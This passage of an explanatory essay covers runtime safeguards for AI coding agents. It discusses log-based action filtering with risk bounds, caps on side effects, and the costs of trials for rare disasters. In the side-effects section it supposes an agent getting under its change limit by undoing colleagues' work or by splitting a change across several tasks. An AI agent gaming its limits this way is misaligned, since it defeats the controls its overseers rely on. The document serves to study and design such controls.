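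*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses past logs to decide which actions to remove. Engineers first describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to edit files. The method estimates how often each action leads from one situation to another and allows for errors in these estimates. It then removes actions until the highest plausible chance of irreversible harm falls below a chosen limit. The limit applies to any agent that stays within the remaining actions, so engineers wouldn't have to repeat the calculation for a new model. In one experiment, Baheri and Wei ran seven agents behind such a filter and recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs.

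The guarantee requires engineers to know every possible result of each action, though not how likely each one is. The listed facts must also include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. The company's logs would fail this condition if they recorded whether an agent ran tests but not whether the task was well specified. Engineers using those logs would estimate a 2.6% risk after testing, although the true risk is 1% for one kind of task and 9% for the other. Baheri and Wei let engineers add a safety margin for missing information, but here the margin would be as much as eight percentage points for a single merge.

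Rare harms are difficult for this method too. Suppose an action has two possible results, one of them a disaster, and the engineers have to estimate 50 combinations of situation and action. For 95% confidence, the margin on the probability of disaster is

½ × √[(2/n) × ln(2 × 50 / 0.05)]

where n is the number of times the logs include that action in that situation. After 1,000 uses without a disaster, the method still has to allow for a 6% risk. After a million, the figure is about 0.2%. To permit an action that could cause a disaster, engineers therefore need an enormous amount of data or a high tolerance for risk. The margin disappears if they know that the action can't cause one.

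### Limiting side effects

The company could instead limit how much an agent changes. For example, it could allow an agent to edit at most ten files per task, start no new services and spend no more than $50. The company doesn't need to know which changes are dangerous, so these limits can prevent harm that nobody foresaw, provided the harm requires a large change of a kind the company measures.

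A limit on an agent's effects must specify which effects count and how to compare them. It also needs a baseline, because some things would have changed without the agent. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent could reduce its measured effect by undoing its colleagues' work. An agent could also stay within a per-task limit by splitting a large change across several tasks.

A limit on side effects also can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones of the same size. It could allow a one-line mistake that causes an outage and block a useful repair that requires edits to 50 files. The coding company could sensibly use such a limit in addition to tests, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

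### When the correlation is still the best guide

A constraint derived from a correlation is most useful when nobody has a good model of the system and harmful actions look much like useful ones. Most of the company's incidents fit this description. Even after it forbids agents to delete customer data and limits the size of their changes, the company may have no better idea for preventing ordinary bugs than requiring tests. The correlation is a reason to try that rule before many others, and the company can then use the results of the trial to decide whether to keep it.

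Some harms are too rare or too serious for a trial. To test whether a rule halves the rate of some disaster, the company would need a trial with about 47 expected disasters without the rule and 24 with it, according to the sample-size formula for rare events. Nobody should accept about 70 disasters to test a rule. If the disaster normally occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the trial needs about 470,000 tasks per arm. If it is rarer, the trial needs more tasks, but the expected number of disasters stays about the same.

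The company can run a trial in a simulation, where a disaster does no damage, or count near misses, which are more common than disasters. Either method can reveal that agents follow the constraint without becoming safer. But the company has to assume that agents behave the same way outside the simulation, or that fewer near misses mean fewer disasters. The second assumption makes near misses a surrogate endpoint, with the same problems that surrogates have in medicine.

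A team that can remove the dangerous action should do so without waiting for a trial. If it can't, a rule based on a correlation may still be worth having if it takes little work to follow and there is a plausible reason it would work. Suppose a disaster would do damage equivalent to 10 million hours of work and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 10,000 hours a year. A rule that halves the risk would reduce that loss by 5,000 hours a year. If following the rule takes 2,000 hours a year, and it either halves the risk or has no effect, it is worth adopting as long as the chance that it works is above 40%.

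The calculation changes if the rule could also raise the risk. For example, engineers might stop reading changes carefully because they know that agents have run the tests. Let p be the chance that the rule halves the risk and q the chance that it raises the risk by half. The rule is worth adopting only if 5,000 × (p − q) is more than 2,000, so p has to exceed q by more than 40 percentage points. The company can improve those odds by keeping its existing checks when it adds the rule.
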